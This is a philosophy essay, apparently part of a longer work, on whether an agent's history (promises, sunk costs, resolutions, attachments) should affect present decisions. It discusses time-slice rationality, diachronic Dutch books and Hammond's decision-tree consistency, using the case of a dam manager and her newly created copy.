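Ties may be an exception. Michael Bratman proposed that if a person intends to do something and remains confident that her grounds support it, she is rationally required to do it or change her assessment. If finishing and cancelling were equally good, a manager who had always intended to finish would then have to finish, while a successor who had formed no intention could do either. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply with a shopper who thinks a red shirt and a blue shirt are equally good and keeps switching between them. They agree that she is indecisive but don't think she fails to govern herself. If Bratman is right, history-independence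 fails, but only where neither choice is worse than the other.

A promise differs from a resolution because it involves other people. The manager can cancel her own plan by changing her mind, but only the farmers can release her from her promise to them. This helps to explain why she can have a reason to keep the promise without having a similar reason to finish the dam. The promise is also the strongest case so far of a past act that *should* influence a later judgement.

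Some people think they owe something similar to their own past selves. The forum post *What We Owe the Past* describes how its writer was confirmed as a Catholic at 17. At 27 his relationship with the church was more complicated, but he still went to mass almost every week, partly because he wanted his self at 37 to take his present commitments seriously. One commenter answered that past selves are "informative, not normative". Another imagined someone who vows at 20 to give money to a charity every month and learns at 30 that the charity does harm. The 20-year-old wanted to make the world better, so keeping the vow would defeat its purpose.

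In the philosopher Dale Dorsey's more careful version of the argument, people who expect their future selves to cooperate with their projects owe the same cooperation to their past selves. Kauppinen objects in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that Dorsey treats the self in two incompatible ways. If past and present selves are distinct, a woman who ignores her past self's projects isn't neglecting anything she owes *herself*, but if they are one person, she has no one else's cooperation to return.

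### Whether past costs can be reasons

Economists usually hold that sunk costs should never affect a decision. As Steele (1996) states the doctrine, a chooser should weigh only the costs they can still avoid, which all lie in the future.

Bass's *Sunk Costs* explains the reasoning behind this view with the same kind of comparison as the one between the manager and the successor. A couple are halfway to a resort, where they have paid a non-refundable deposit of $100, when they realise that they feel unwell and would have a better weekend at home. A second couple are in the same position, with the same preferences, expectations and money in the bank, but they paid no deposit and started with $100 less. The second couple should obviously turn back. The same considerations apply to the couple who paid, so they should turn back too.

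Bass then points out that the same reasoning works against promises. He imagines that he has promised to take in a neighbour's mail and then falls ill, so that the effort now exactly balances the neighbour's likely annoyance. Someone with the same preferences, assets and expectations who had promised nothing could reasonably take in the mail or leave it. Standard decision theory therefore implies that the promise makes no difference, which few people believe. A defender of the theory might say that a person who breaks a promise loses something of value, which is being a promise-keeper. But the travellers could equally say that they value being people who never waste a deposit. The theory doesn't restrict what people may value, so it gives no grounds for accepting one defence and rejecting the other. Bass concludes that the theory is incomplete.

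His challenge also applies to history-independence, since both rest on the same comparison. The best reply is probably that a promise gives someone else a claim, while a deposit does not. The resort has its money and doesn't mind whether the couple turn up. Bass's example of a deathbed promise fits this reply. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not harm the promiser's reputation. Yet most people take such promises especially seriously, and the one person who could have released the promiser is dead.

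Bass also describes a case in which he thinks past effort should count for its own sake. A composer has written part of a symphony and is wondering whether to finish it. If she does, the chords she wrote six weeks ago will be the opening of a symphony rather than of a fragment. The parts of a symphony are worth more together, so finishing it can make her earlier work more valuable. Bass thinks this may properly tip the decision when the other considerations are nearly balanced.

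On Kauppinen's definition, a past investment is sunk only if nothing a person can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. If someone pays $120 for a concert ticket and is then given a ticket to hear a band they prefer on the same night, they should hear the band they prefer, because using the first ticket wouldn't make buying it a better investment.

Jerry, a lawyer who was once an alcoholic and an addict, has to choose between two jobs that are equally worthwhile and would make him equally happy. One is helping immigrants, and the other is helping young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or drink. If he takes the job with young people, he can use what he learned in his worst years, and those years will no longer have been a total loss. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a self-interested reason to take that job, even if he would never think about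 his past if he took the other one.

Kauppinen borrows a reply from the philosopher Arthur Danto to the objection that nothing can improve the past. In 1618, even a chronicler who knew everything that was happening could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Later events made it true that the war began that year, without causing anything in 1618. Kauppinen argues that humans are by nature agents who pursue aims over long periods, so it is good for them when their efforts contribute to worthwhile aims, and better when their success reflects effort and skill.

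Critics can reject this account of what is good for people, and its implications for the dam are limited. If the dam is still worth building, finishing it might make the manager's ten years of work better for her, and her successor would gain nothing comparable. But she is supposed to be deciding for the ministry, not for herself. If the dam is no longer worth building, finishing it won't redeem much. She could still give those years some value, as Jerry did, by using what she learned to improve the estimates for the next project.

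Another argument concerns other people's losses. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), suggests that we might want others' sacrifices for a valuable goal not to be in vain. Two villages have moved to make way for the dam, and the manager may want their loss to have served some purpose. Her successor can want this just as much, so Kelly's reason is compatible with history-independence. Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) observes that Kelly is defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, more than the honouring of sunk costs as such.

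Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, defends a temptation closer to the manager's. A person who has paid $100 for an opera ticket, and would now rather stay at home, feels some pressure to go. Doody compares this person with a customer who asks the box office to change a $1,000 note and gets nine $100 notes and, by mistake, an opera ticket that looks like the tenth. That customer has also lost $100 to the opera, but doesn't feel the same pressure. Doody explains that someone who buys a ticket and stays at home has visibly made a series of choices that turned out worse than another series would have. Going to the opera hides this and lets them tell a more flattering story about themselves. Doody argues that it can be reasonable to care about such stories, because humans depend on cooperation and want others to see them as good teammates.

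This plausibly explains why the manager wants to finish the dam, and it may even give her a reason to, if she cares about her career. But acting on that reason would mean concealing a mistake from the people she is deciding for. The successor has no mistake to conceal, and the ministry does not benefit from making the manager look better. Doody's argument gives good reason to think that history does influence judgement, but much less reason to think that it should influence this decision.

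### Regret and attachment

A choice can also change a person's values so much that they can no longer wish they had chosen differently. The best-known example is in Williams's essay "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reprints. A painter, loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin, turns away from people who have pressing claims on him to live a life in which he can paint. He can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams held that only success could justify the choice, so any justification must come afterwards. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him painting, his choice would have been for nothing, but he would never find out whether it had been wrong, because only his failure as a painter could show that.

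If Williams is right, the agent's later position partly determines whether the original choice was justified. R. Jay Wallace thinks this is a mistake. In his *Replies* to critics of his book *The View from Here*, he compares Gauguin with a teenage girl, an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. The girl decides to have a child when she is far too young to look after it properly. She has strong reasons not to, but she comes to love the child, who would not exist if she had waited. She can still feel pain about the decision, but she can't wish on balance that she had decided otherwise. Wallace argues that loving someone commits us to affirming their existence, and therefore whatever was necessary for it. He calls this the *affirmation dynamic*.

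But the girl's decision was still wrong. Wallace says the same about Gauguin, who may be unable to regret leaving his family and yet have had no justification for it. On this view, people's attachments affect which past choices they can regret, but not which of those choices were right.

On Wallace's view, a scholar who is attached to an elite university may be committed to affirming a history of oppression and inequality, because such universities might not exist in their present form without it. Wallace admits that nobody could think such things worthy of affirmation, and he accepts Nagel's description of some of his conclusions as "outrageous".

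Jimmy Lenman, one of Wallace's critics, points out that the mother can wish she had had the same child later, perhaps from a frozen embryo. Wallace replies that she can also recognize that if she had actually waited, this child would never have existed. Another critic, Karen Jones, argues that people can love someone, and devote themselves to them, without taking any view on whether the events that led to that person's existence should have happened. Wallace concedes that this is possible for people who merely appreciate something valuable, but he thinks deep attachment involves more. His evidence is mostly that readers find the example of the mother convincing, so Jones's objection still seems unresolved.

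Attachment to the past need not affect decisions about the future. In *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, Golub (2019) describes an actor, Greta, who took a job with a director she knew had been accused of sexual misconduct. She thinks she was wrong to take it and would not do such a thing again, but she doesn't wish she had turned it down. Golub argues that these attitudes are consistent because Greta can be attached to particular things that came from the job, and to the way it shaped her, but can't yet be attached in that way to whatever a similar mistake might bring.

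The manager could be in Greta's position. If she met her husband on the building site, she may be unable to wish she had rejected the dam, but her marriage gives her no reason to finish it. She might also feel what Williams called *agent-regret*. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from a passenger in the cab, and may want to make amends. Similarly, the manager may feel she should apologise in person to the villagers who had to move, while her successor would feel no such need. Even if this gives her a reason to make amends for the dam, it doesn't give her a reason to complete it.

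Her attachment to the dam itself is a harder case. According to Wallace, someone who values a thing tends to be anxious when it is threatened and sad when it is destroyed. After ten years the manager may love the dam without being wrong about any facts. She then has an aim that her successor lacks, so history-independence allows her to finish the dam because she loves it. But an agent that came to love whatever it had chosen would always satisfy this condition, however stubborn it was.

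This is the most serious problem that the accumulation argument raises for history-independence. The manager's case has a solution because her office determines which aims should count. The ministry wants water at a reasonable cost, so her love of the dam should not count. A novelist deciding whether to finish a book she loves has no such office. Her aims are her own, her earlier choices helped to form them, and it would be odd to tell her to decide as if she didn't love the book.

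### Owning one's motives

Some philosophers think history matters even more deeply, because an agent's motives are its own only if they developed in the right way. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses Alfred Mele's case of two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed her values in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Many people think only the first is autonomous. Since the two are now mentally identical, any difference in autonomy must come from their pasts.

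Harry Frankfurt appears to have denied that the twins differ in any way that matters. David Shoemaker suggested that the brainwashed twin lacks the ability to reflect critically on her values. Weimer answers that the brainwashers could leave this ability intact and make the implanted values so central that she uses them to judge everything else.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza similarly argued that whether an agent owns its control over its actions is essentially a question about its history. Räz (2016), who notes this in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues further that nothing can be an agent without learning, because agency requires control and an agent has to learn control. He illustrates this with a simple computer program that defends a line of positions. An attacker shows an arrow before each move, and at first the program's responses are unrelated to what the arrows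 mean. Successful blocks earn a reward, which makes the same response more likely next time. As the program learns, its behaviour depends more on its own experience and less on its designers. Räz adds that being influenced by the past isn't enough for learning, and so isn't enough for control.

These theories imply that an agent with no history is impossible, or at least could not be autonomous, but they don't imply that its history should affect its verdicts. Doctors have to learn medicine somewhere, but two who trained in different cities can rightly give a patient the same diagnosis. A motive also doesn't deserve to count merely because the agent acquired it freely. In another of Mele's examples, Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately becomes addicted to heroin for her research. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the craving. She developed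 the desire autonomously, but Mele argues that she no longer possesses it autonomously. The manager's pride in the dam may have a similar history, since she chose the project freely and may now be unable to stop wanting it to succeed.

### An agent created a moment ago

A thought experiment can separate what an agent needs in order to judge from what it happens to get from its past. Imagine that, by accident, an exact copy of the manager came into existence a minute ago, with all her values, skills and apparent memories. The copy has never learned or chosen anything. On Räz's view she isn't yet an agent, and a historical theorist may doubt that her values are her own. But unlike in Mele's case, nobody overrode her will to give her these values. If someone handed her the file on the dam, she could compare the estimates and reach a decision just as the manager would, so it is hard to say what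 her judgement would lack.

If the copy can judge, then judgement requires a standpoint but not a history. The accumulation argument is right that an agent can't set aside all its values and still decide. But it doesn't follow that the agent depends on its past, because it needs the values themselves, however it acquired them.

The copy is no more objective than the manager, though. She never approved anything, but she loves the dam just as much, is just as reluctant to admit a mistake, and will read the new estimate just as generously. An agent can therefore have no such history and still have all the biases that it usually produces. The copy will also start to build her own history as soon as she makes her first decision.

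Only the manager promised the farmers that the water would come. The copy seems to remember making that promise, but she never spoke to them. If she discovered how she came to exist, she could still use what she knows about the contractor, since the invoices would confirm it, but she would have to conclude that she had promised nothing. She also has not done ten years of work that the finished dam could redeem. Yet the two women's minds are exactly alike. According to time-slice rationality, what is rational for someone at a moment depends only on their mental states at that moment. Anyone who thinks the promise gives the manager a reason the copy lacks must therefore reject that view or explain how a person can have a reason that makes no difference to what it is rational for her to do.

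## The reply that rationality depends only on the present

Time-slice rationality makes no distinction between the manager and her copy, because their present mental states are exactly alike. The philosopher Brian Hedden named the view in *Time-Slice Rationality*, and Sarah Moss has defended a similar one. A *time-slice* is a person at one moment. MIT's *Using reason, again and again* quotes Hedden's examples, "So there's me now, me yesterday, me next year". He thinks we should ask whether each time-slice is rational, not whether the whole person is.

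Hedden's view consists of two principles. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't depend directly on the attitudes they have at other times. The past still matters indirectly, because it affects what is in the person's mind now. The second, *Impartiality*, is that a person's beliefs about what they thought in the past or will think in the future should play the same role in their reasoning as their beliefs about what other people think.

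Hedden considers an apparent counterexample to the view that rationality depends only on the present. A physicist, Fickle Frank, changes his mind three times in a day about whether there are many universes, without getting any new evidence. The physicists at a conference hold the same range of views between them, but only Frank seems irrational. This suggests that people have to agree with themselves over time in a way that they don't have to agree with each other. Hedden answers that the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they should agree too.

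### Identity, memory and access

Hedden's main argument uses cases where it is unclear whether someone is the same person as before. In one, a machine in New York scans and vaporises a woman, then builds one exact duplicate of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. Suppose the duplicate in Los Angeles learns something new. Hedden argues that we can work out what she should believe from her evidence, without first deciding whether she is the woman from New York. But a rule that ties people's beliefs to their own earlier beliefs would require us to decide that first.

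A defender of such rules could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with the original. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and it's hard to see how a precise rule could account for them. He also asks why continuity with someone should affect what a person ought to believe, when it is usually not evidence about the matter in question.

However, this argument may also count against rules about a single moment. It is irrational for one person to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, but two people can each hold one of these beliefs without being irrational. So even a rule about a single moment depends on who is who, as Hedden later pointed out in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*. For some puzzle cases where it is unclear whether there is one agent or several, his solution is that there are vastly more agents than we might have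 thought. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has less reason to reject rules across time just because they depend on identity.

Undetected memory loss provides a second argument. In a case Hedden takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains when you arrive. You go by the mountains, and while you are there you can be certain of it. But once you arrive, you would have the same memory whichever way you had come, so your confidence that you came by the mountains should fall to one half. Your earlier certainty doesn't help, because you can no longer tell that it was justified. Ordinary forgetting can also make it rational to lose certainty, so someone who is certain today that they had cereal for breakfast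 shouldn't still be certain in ten years, when they have forgotten the meal.

Both arguments are based on the idea that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental states. Telling someone to carry out yesterday's plan is useless if they have forgotten it, just as telling them to buy the winning lottery ticket is useless if they can't tell which ticket will win.

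Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts this idea but denies that it rules out requirements that apply across time. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because at any single instant it only occupies its own space. But movement takes time, and so does reasoning. A person can break the order "Don't move!", though not at a single instant.

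Podgorski imagines a friend, Minnie, who lies constantly but is too superstitious to break a promise made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to his party. He reasons that she will come, but forgets the date at the moment he forms the belief. The evidence he has at that moment suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks forming the belief is still rational, because he is responding to the evidence he had while reasoning.

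In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds such cases unconvincing, but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning if they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. The disagreement matters little for the manager, because Podgorski's requirements apply to a process while it is going on. They might govern how she reads the new estimate this week, but they wouldn't give any authority to an approval she gave ten years ago.

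### A rule about present evidence

The standard rule for changing one's beliefs over time is *conditionalization*. Suppose an engineer thinks that if a survey finds cracked rock under a dam, there is a 75% chance that the dam will leak. If the survey then finds cracked rock, and she learns nothing else, she should become 75% confident of a leak. In symbols, if P₀ gives her probabilities before she learns E, and P₁ gives them afterwards, then for any claim H

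P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

This rule makes her new belief depend on her old ones. Hedden replaces it with *synchronic conditionalization*, which uses only her present total evidence, T:

P₁(H) = P(H | T).

Here P is the one rational *prior*, the probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence, and not her own earlier opinion. If her evidence was T₀ and she now learns E as well, her new probability for H should be P(H | T₀ and E). She would get the same number by starting with P(H | T₀) and conditionalizing on E. So an agent who follows Hedden's rule also conforms to the old one as long as it only gains evidence. The two rules differ when it loses evidence. When the traveller arrives in Shangri La, the old rule leaves the traveller certain about the mountains, while Hedden's gives a probability of one half.

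Hedden's rule requires that any body of evidence have only one rational response, a claim he calls *Uniqueness*. If several priors were rational, a person's only justification for using theirs would be that they happened to start with it, which Hedden calls a "mere historical accident". Gideon Rosen has argued against Uniqueness on the grounds that jurors can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. Hedden replies that jurors' total evidence differs because it includes their memories and background knowledge, and that a juror can be less than ideally rational without being unreasonable in the everyday sense.

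He admits that all attempts to pick out the right prior by a few formal principles have failed. He thinks less formal considerations, such as simplicity and explanatory power, determine it instead. Where these conflict, an agent should keep its opinion imprecise enough to cover all the resulting priors rather than choose between them. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, complains that the new rule amounts to telling people to have the beliefs they ought to have, which is good advice but "a little empty" as a theory. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, also criticises the attempt to replace updating rules with rules about single moments that imitate them over time.

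Hedden treats trust in one's own opinions similarly, and suggests deferring to anyone who has more evidence than you and assesses it rationally, whether that is your future self, your past self or a weather forecaster. This would replace the principle of *reflection*, under which people should adopt now any belief they expect to have later. Someone who expects to believe tonight, when drunk, that they can drive home safely shouldn't believe it now. By Hedden's standard, the manager has no reason to defer to the opinion she held when she approved the dam, because she had seen ten fewer years of invoices then.

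### The manager without her past

Time-slice rationality is the most direct defence of a history-independent agent because it makes that independence follow from what rationality is. A defender doesn't have to argue case by case that promises, sunk costs and resolutions give no reason to act. Hedden extended the view to action in *Reasons without persons*. According to the book's catalogue summary, its central claim is that past beliefs and actions should not affect what it is rational to do, since they are not part of a person's present perspective. On this view, the manager can remember approving the dam and can see the wall in the river, but the past approval itself gives her no further reason to act.

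Synchronicity alone would not establish this. As Doody observes in a later discussion of the view, "follow through on the plans you *believe* you made yesterday" is a rule about present mental states, so it satisfies Synchronicity. A manager who followed it would finish the dam because she remembered deciding to. Impartiality rules this out because her belief that she decided to build the dam should have the same weight for her as it has for her successor, who also knows about the decision.

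On this view, the manager is also irrational when she reads the new estimate too generously out of pride. She may not dwell on the pages that count against the dam, but she has read them and they are still part of her evidence. Hedden treats such wishful reasoning as irrational.

Her promise to the farmers is harder to reconcile with this view. Lenman reports that Hedden offers two ways to deal with promises. One is to separate morality from rationality, so that the manager can have a moral obligation that her copy lacks even though the same choice is rational for both. The other is to adopt a utilitarian morality, which counts only the amount of welfare, not whose it is or who promised what. Lenman objects that Hedden later seems to rely on the second without arguing for it. The first is easier to accept, but it limits the defence, because if the manager can have a moral obligation because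 of what she did, an agent whose rationality is independent of its history may still have to look at that history to find out what it ought to do.

### Plans, changes of mind and costly sequences

Making plans may seem pointless if yesterday's decision has no authority today. According to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency*, plans help people with limited time and attention by settling some questions in advance, raising others about how to carry out the plan, and ruling out conflicting options.

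Ferrero, who also held that resolutions have no binding force, answered this worry in his dissertation, *Making Up One's Self* (2002). If I can assume that I will still be rational on Friday, I can predict what I will decide then and arrange other things around it, without binding myself. If the future is too uncertain for that, I can make preparations now that will make the action worth doing later. *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner, 2021) describes a similar view held by the philosopher John Broome, that the way intentions settle what we do emerges from requirements that apply at single moments.

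Plans usually leave out details, though. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rational people must fill these in as they go, so a theory of rationality needs at least one rule across time. It also explores a way to do without one. Such a rule would require the manager to work out how to build the dam as long as she still planned to build it. It wouldn't require her to keep the plan when a new estimate gave her reason to reconsider.

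Frank's changes of mind are a second problem. If Uniqueness is true, at most one of his opinions fits his evidence, so he is irrational for most of the day even if he breaks no rule about how beliefs should change over time. Podgorski objects that this depends on what counts as evidence. If Frank's evidence includes his own beliefs, it changes whenever they do. If it includes only his present experience, it is too little to support any theory of physics. Hedden says his view is compatible with many accounts of evidence, but he doesn't defend one that would solve this problem. He mentions a fallback requirement that people at each moment not be *disposed* to change their minds at random. But he admits this might sometimes permit dramatic changes, since people don't always act on their dispositions.

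Uniqueness is less plausible for preferences. Nobody thinks rationality requires people to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, so someone who prefers chocolate on Monday and vanilla on Tuesday may be rational on both days. Moss accepts that changing one's mind can be rational. She suggests quick, unreflective or repeated changes look irrational because they may not be genuine changes of mind.

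Unstable attitudes can also cost money. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the survey will find cracked rock. She still thinks cracked rock would make a leak 75% likely, but if the survey finds cracked rock, she will become only 65% confident of a leak. A bookmaker offers her the first two bets below before the survey, and the third only if it finds cracked rock. The amounts come from Hedden.

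| Result | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cracked rock | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |
| Cracked rock, dam leaks | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| Cracked rock, no leak | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by the probabilities she has when it is offered. If the bookmaker adds a cent each time, she should accept them all, and she then loses almost $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a *diachronic Dutch book*, and many take it to show that breaking the updating rule is irrational.

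Hedden compares the engineer's earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither did. Similarly, each of the engineer's selves gains by accepting the bets it is offered and wishes the other had refused. Two prisoners can end up with a result they both dislike without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks the engineer can too. The prisoners don't care about each other, while the engineer presumably cares about her future self. But her selves lose money because they disagree about which bets will serve their shared interests, not because they are selfish.

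Hedden had already answered arguments of this kind in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), using the idea that rationality applies to decisions, not to the actions that follow from them. At any moment a person can decide only what to do then, and whether they complete a sequence of actions depends on what they decide later.

This is a good reason not to infer from the loss that any one of her decisions was irrational, but the loss still matters. In a variation on an example of Parfit's that Lenman discusses, a Russian nobleman gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative ones in his old age, so that the gifts cancel out and he might as well have kept his money. Hedden compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful to have but not irrational to lack. Lenman thinks a theory that sets aside so much of what helps people think well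 fails to describe what rationality is. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms every belief and makes every decision at random and, by a fluke, gets them all right. She satisfies Hedden's requirements at every moment, but it would be strange to call her rational.

### Why there seem to be rules across time

If you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, and then another nickel to swap back, you end up with the same banana and two fewer nickels. This seems irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why it would seem so even if no rules of rationality applied across time. He doesn't argue that no such rules exist.

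Doody says that a person suffers *diachronic misfortune* when a series of choices leaves them worse off, by their own standards, than another series they could have chosen. Anyone who loses a sensible bet suffers it, so it isn't always irrational. He compares two game shows to find out when it seems irrational.

In the first case, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in box B. A moment later you prefer skiing, so you take box A and give up the voucher. Putting the voucher in box B was reasonable as long as you thought your preference was at least as likely to last as to change, and so was taking box A, given what you then wanted. Yet most people would think you had behaved irrationally.

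In the second case, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and you prefer the ranch throughout. Everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that the ranch is in box A, so you take that box. You have again missed out on $50, but this time you just seem unlucky.

Doody thinks the difference is that in the first show you could have hidden your misfortune. If you had taken box B, you would have looked like someone who wanted a beach holiday all along and got it with $50 to spare. In the second show, everyone would have known that you had lost a bet whichever box you took. He thinks this matters because people want to tell a flattering story about themselves, which is also his explanation of why they go to an opera they no longer want to see. Someone who takes box A in the first show gives up an easy chance to tell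 such a story for the sake of a slight preference. That can be irrational at the moment of choosing, because it doesn't best serve what the person wants then. The apparent rule across time is therefore just the ordinary requirement to act on one's present aims, which include telling a flattering story.

Doody again traces this wish to the need to look like a good teammate, someone who is predictable and rarely loses bets. Losing a bet about your own preferences looks especially bad, since you should know them better than anyone. Over time, he suggests, people came to want a flattering story for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet things even when the sweetener has no calories. This would explain why the desire persists when nobody is watching. He calls this account speculative but cites psychological research showing that people try to appear consistent even in private.

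The story has to be believable as well as flattering. If you hire a suit to impress someone at a party and then learn she isn't coming, you can still wear it, because people wear suits to parties. If you hire a raincoat for a camping trip and the sun shines, you feel no pressure to wear it, because nobody would believe you wanted to wear one in the sun.

Doody tests the explanation on Sartre's example of a student who must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his sick mother. In Doody's version, the student joins the army, completes basic training, then changes his mind and goes home. He could have hidden his misfortune by staying in the army, but few people would call him irrational for leaving. Doody gives three reasons for this. So much is at stake that the student's wish for a good story should count for little. Months have passed, so the change is less jarring. And the decision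 may change what kind of person he is, which would give him less reason to make his new life fit the old story.

An alien that cared nothing about its reputation, and so had no desire for a flattering story, would be a harder case. Many people would still think it irrational if it took box A in the first show. Doody answers that we shouldn't trust this intuition. People call others irrational partly to pressure them to be predictable, and we may be judging the alien as though it lived among us. But someone who believes in rules across time can explain the intuition more simply, by saying that the alien broke one. Doody's account fits the human cases well, but it can't show that there are no such rules.

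If Doody is right, the manager's past decision influences her through her present desire to look like someone who approved a good dam.

### The origin of present aims

A past decision can affect a present choice in two ways that are easy to confuse. If the manager finishes the dam because she approved it, she treats her past approval as a reason in itself. If she finishes it because she has come to love it, she is acting on a present aim that her past decision helped to produce. Time-slice rationality rules out the first reason. It permits the second unless the aim itself is flawed, and how she came to have the aim doesn't settle whether it is.

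Starting beliefs raise the same issue. If Uniqueness is true, an ideally rational agent's prior doesn't depend on where it grew up or who taught it. But actual people get their sense of what is plausible from their genes, parents and teachers, and learning that only one prior is rational wouldn't tell them which one. If Uniqueness is false, two rational agents with the same evidence may disagree because they started from different priors.

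Hedden's book, as Lenman reports it, makes a similar claim about aims. According to *Preference Uniqueness*, there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences, which rank complete ways the world might be. Hedden argues that the basic facts about what is good are probably knowable without evidence, as mathematics is, and that an ideally rational agent would know all such facts. It would therefore know which of any two worlds was better. If this is right, an ideal agent's aims do not depend on its history, and it could be objective in a much stronger sense than history-independence requires.

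Lenman finds the argument far too quick for such a strong conclusion. He doubts that there are any very interesting facts about value that don't depend on human nature and society, and he points out that nobody has preferences about complete worlds, because they are too complicated to think about. He also notices a tension in Hedden's use of Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday, but minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Hedden uses the example to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. But the man's fault seems to be that his concerns change when Tuesday arrives, and Hedden had argued that this kind of instability isn't irrational.

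Without Preference Uniqueness, time-slice rationality allows rational agents to inherit different aims from their pasts. One official who grew up in a village that a reservoir flooded may care most about people's homes, while another who grew up during a drought may care most about water. Both would still be history-independent, and they could disagree about the dam even if neither gave any weight to an earlier decision.

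An agent's evidence can have a similar origin. Hedden considers someone whose prejudice makes them forget the evidence against a belief, and who later loses the prejudice. He thinks the belief may now be rational, because it fits the evidence the person still has. He would say the same if the prejudice had kept them from ever coming across that evidence. Suppose the manager's pride once kept her from visiting failed dams. She has since got over it and doesn't know that it affected what she saw. On Hedden's view, her confidence in the next dam can be perfectly rational, even though she would be less confident if she had never been proud.

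## What decision theory says about ignoring the path taken

A series of choices, like the engineer's three bets, can leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. Decision theorists study this risk with *decision trees*, which are diagrams that start at one point and branch wherever the agent has to choose or something uncertain happens. Each path through the tree is one way events could go, and it ends in an outcome. A *plan* specifies a choice for every point where the agent might have to make one.

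When an agent is partway through a tree, it can no longer reach the branches it has left behind. What remains is a smaller tree that starts where the agent now is. The economist Peter Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, requires the agent to choose there as if the smaller tree were the whole problem. Suppose T is the full tree, T(n) is the part that starts at a point n, and β(T, m) is the set of choices that the agent's rule permits at a point m. Hammond's principle is that

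β(T(n), m) = β(T, m)

for every choice point m in T(n). He calls this "almost tautological", because someone who has reached n really faces only T(n). If the manager of the half-built dam and her successor face the same remaining tree, the principle gives them the same verdict, even though only she made the choices that led to it.

Hammond adds two further requirements. The rule must cover every possible finite tree, and if two trees offer the same range of outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must find the same results acceptable in both, however the trees arrange the choices in time. He shows that an agent meeting all three requirements must rank risky prospects consistently, and that its ranking must satisfy the *independence axiom*, which says that if the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a chance of A, with Q otherwise, to the same chance of B, with Q otherwise. If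 its choices also don't jump when probabilities change slightly, the agent must maximise *expected utility*, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding these up and choosing the prospect with the highest total.

### Why expected utility makes the past irrelevant

It is easier to see why an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies Hammond's principle. Suppose the ministry is waiting for a survey of the rock under the dam. There is a 70% chance that the rock is sound, in which case finishing the dam is worth 80 units. If the rock is cracked, the ministry can repair it, which is worth 20, or cancel the dam, which is worth 35. Its two plans have these values:

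- Repair if cracked: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62
- Cancel if cracked: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 35 = 66.5

The 56 units from sound rock appear in both totals, so which plan is better depends only on whether 35 is more than 20. If the survey finds cracked rock, the ministry compares the same two numbers. It would make the same decision whether sound rock was worth 8 units or 800. In general, if the agent reaches a choice between A and B with probability p, the plans differ in value by p × [U(A) − U(B)], because the value of what happens if the agent doesn't reach the choice cancels out.

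The agent is therefore *dynamically consistent*, meaning that at each later step it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. If it forgets the plan and works out the best choice afresh, it will get the same answer. This holds only if the agent updates its beliefs by conditionalization, its values stay the same, and what happens on one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do on another. The survey meets the last condition, since the state of the rock doesn't depend on what the ministry would do about cracks.

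Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates his argument in terms of regret over mistakes that the agent could have foreseen, excluding regret over bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. But he realises that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. The price of the car is part of both options, so it shouldn't affect his decision about the radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid all regrets of this kind only if its preferences satisfy independence and some related conditions.

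### A parent with one treat

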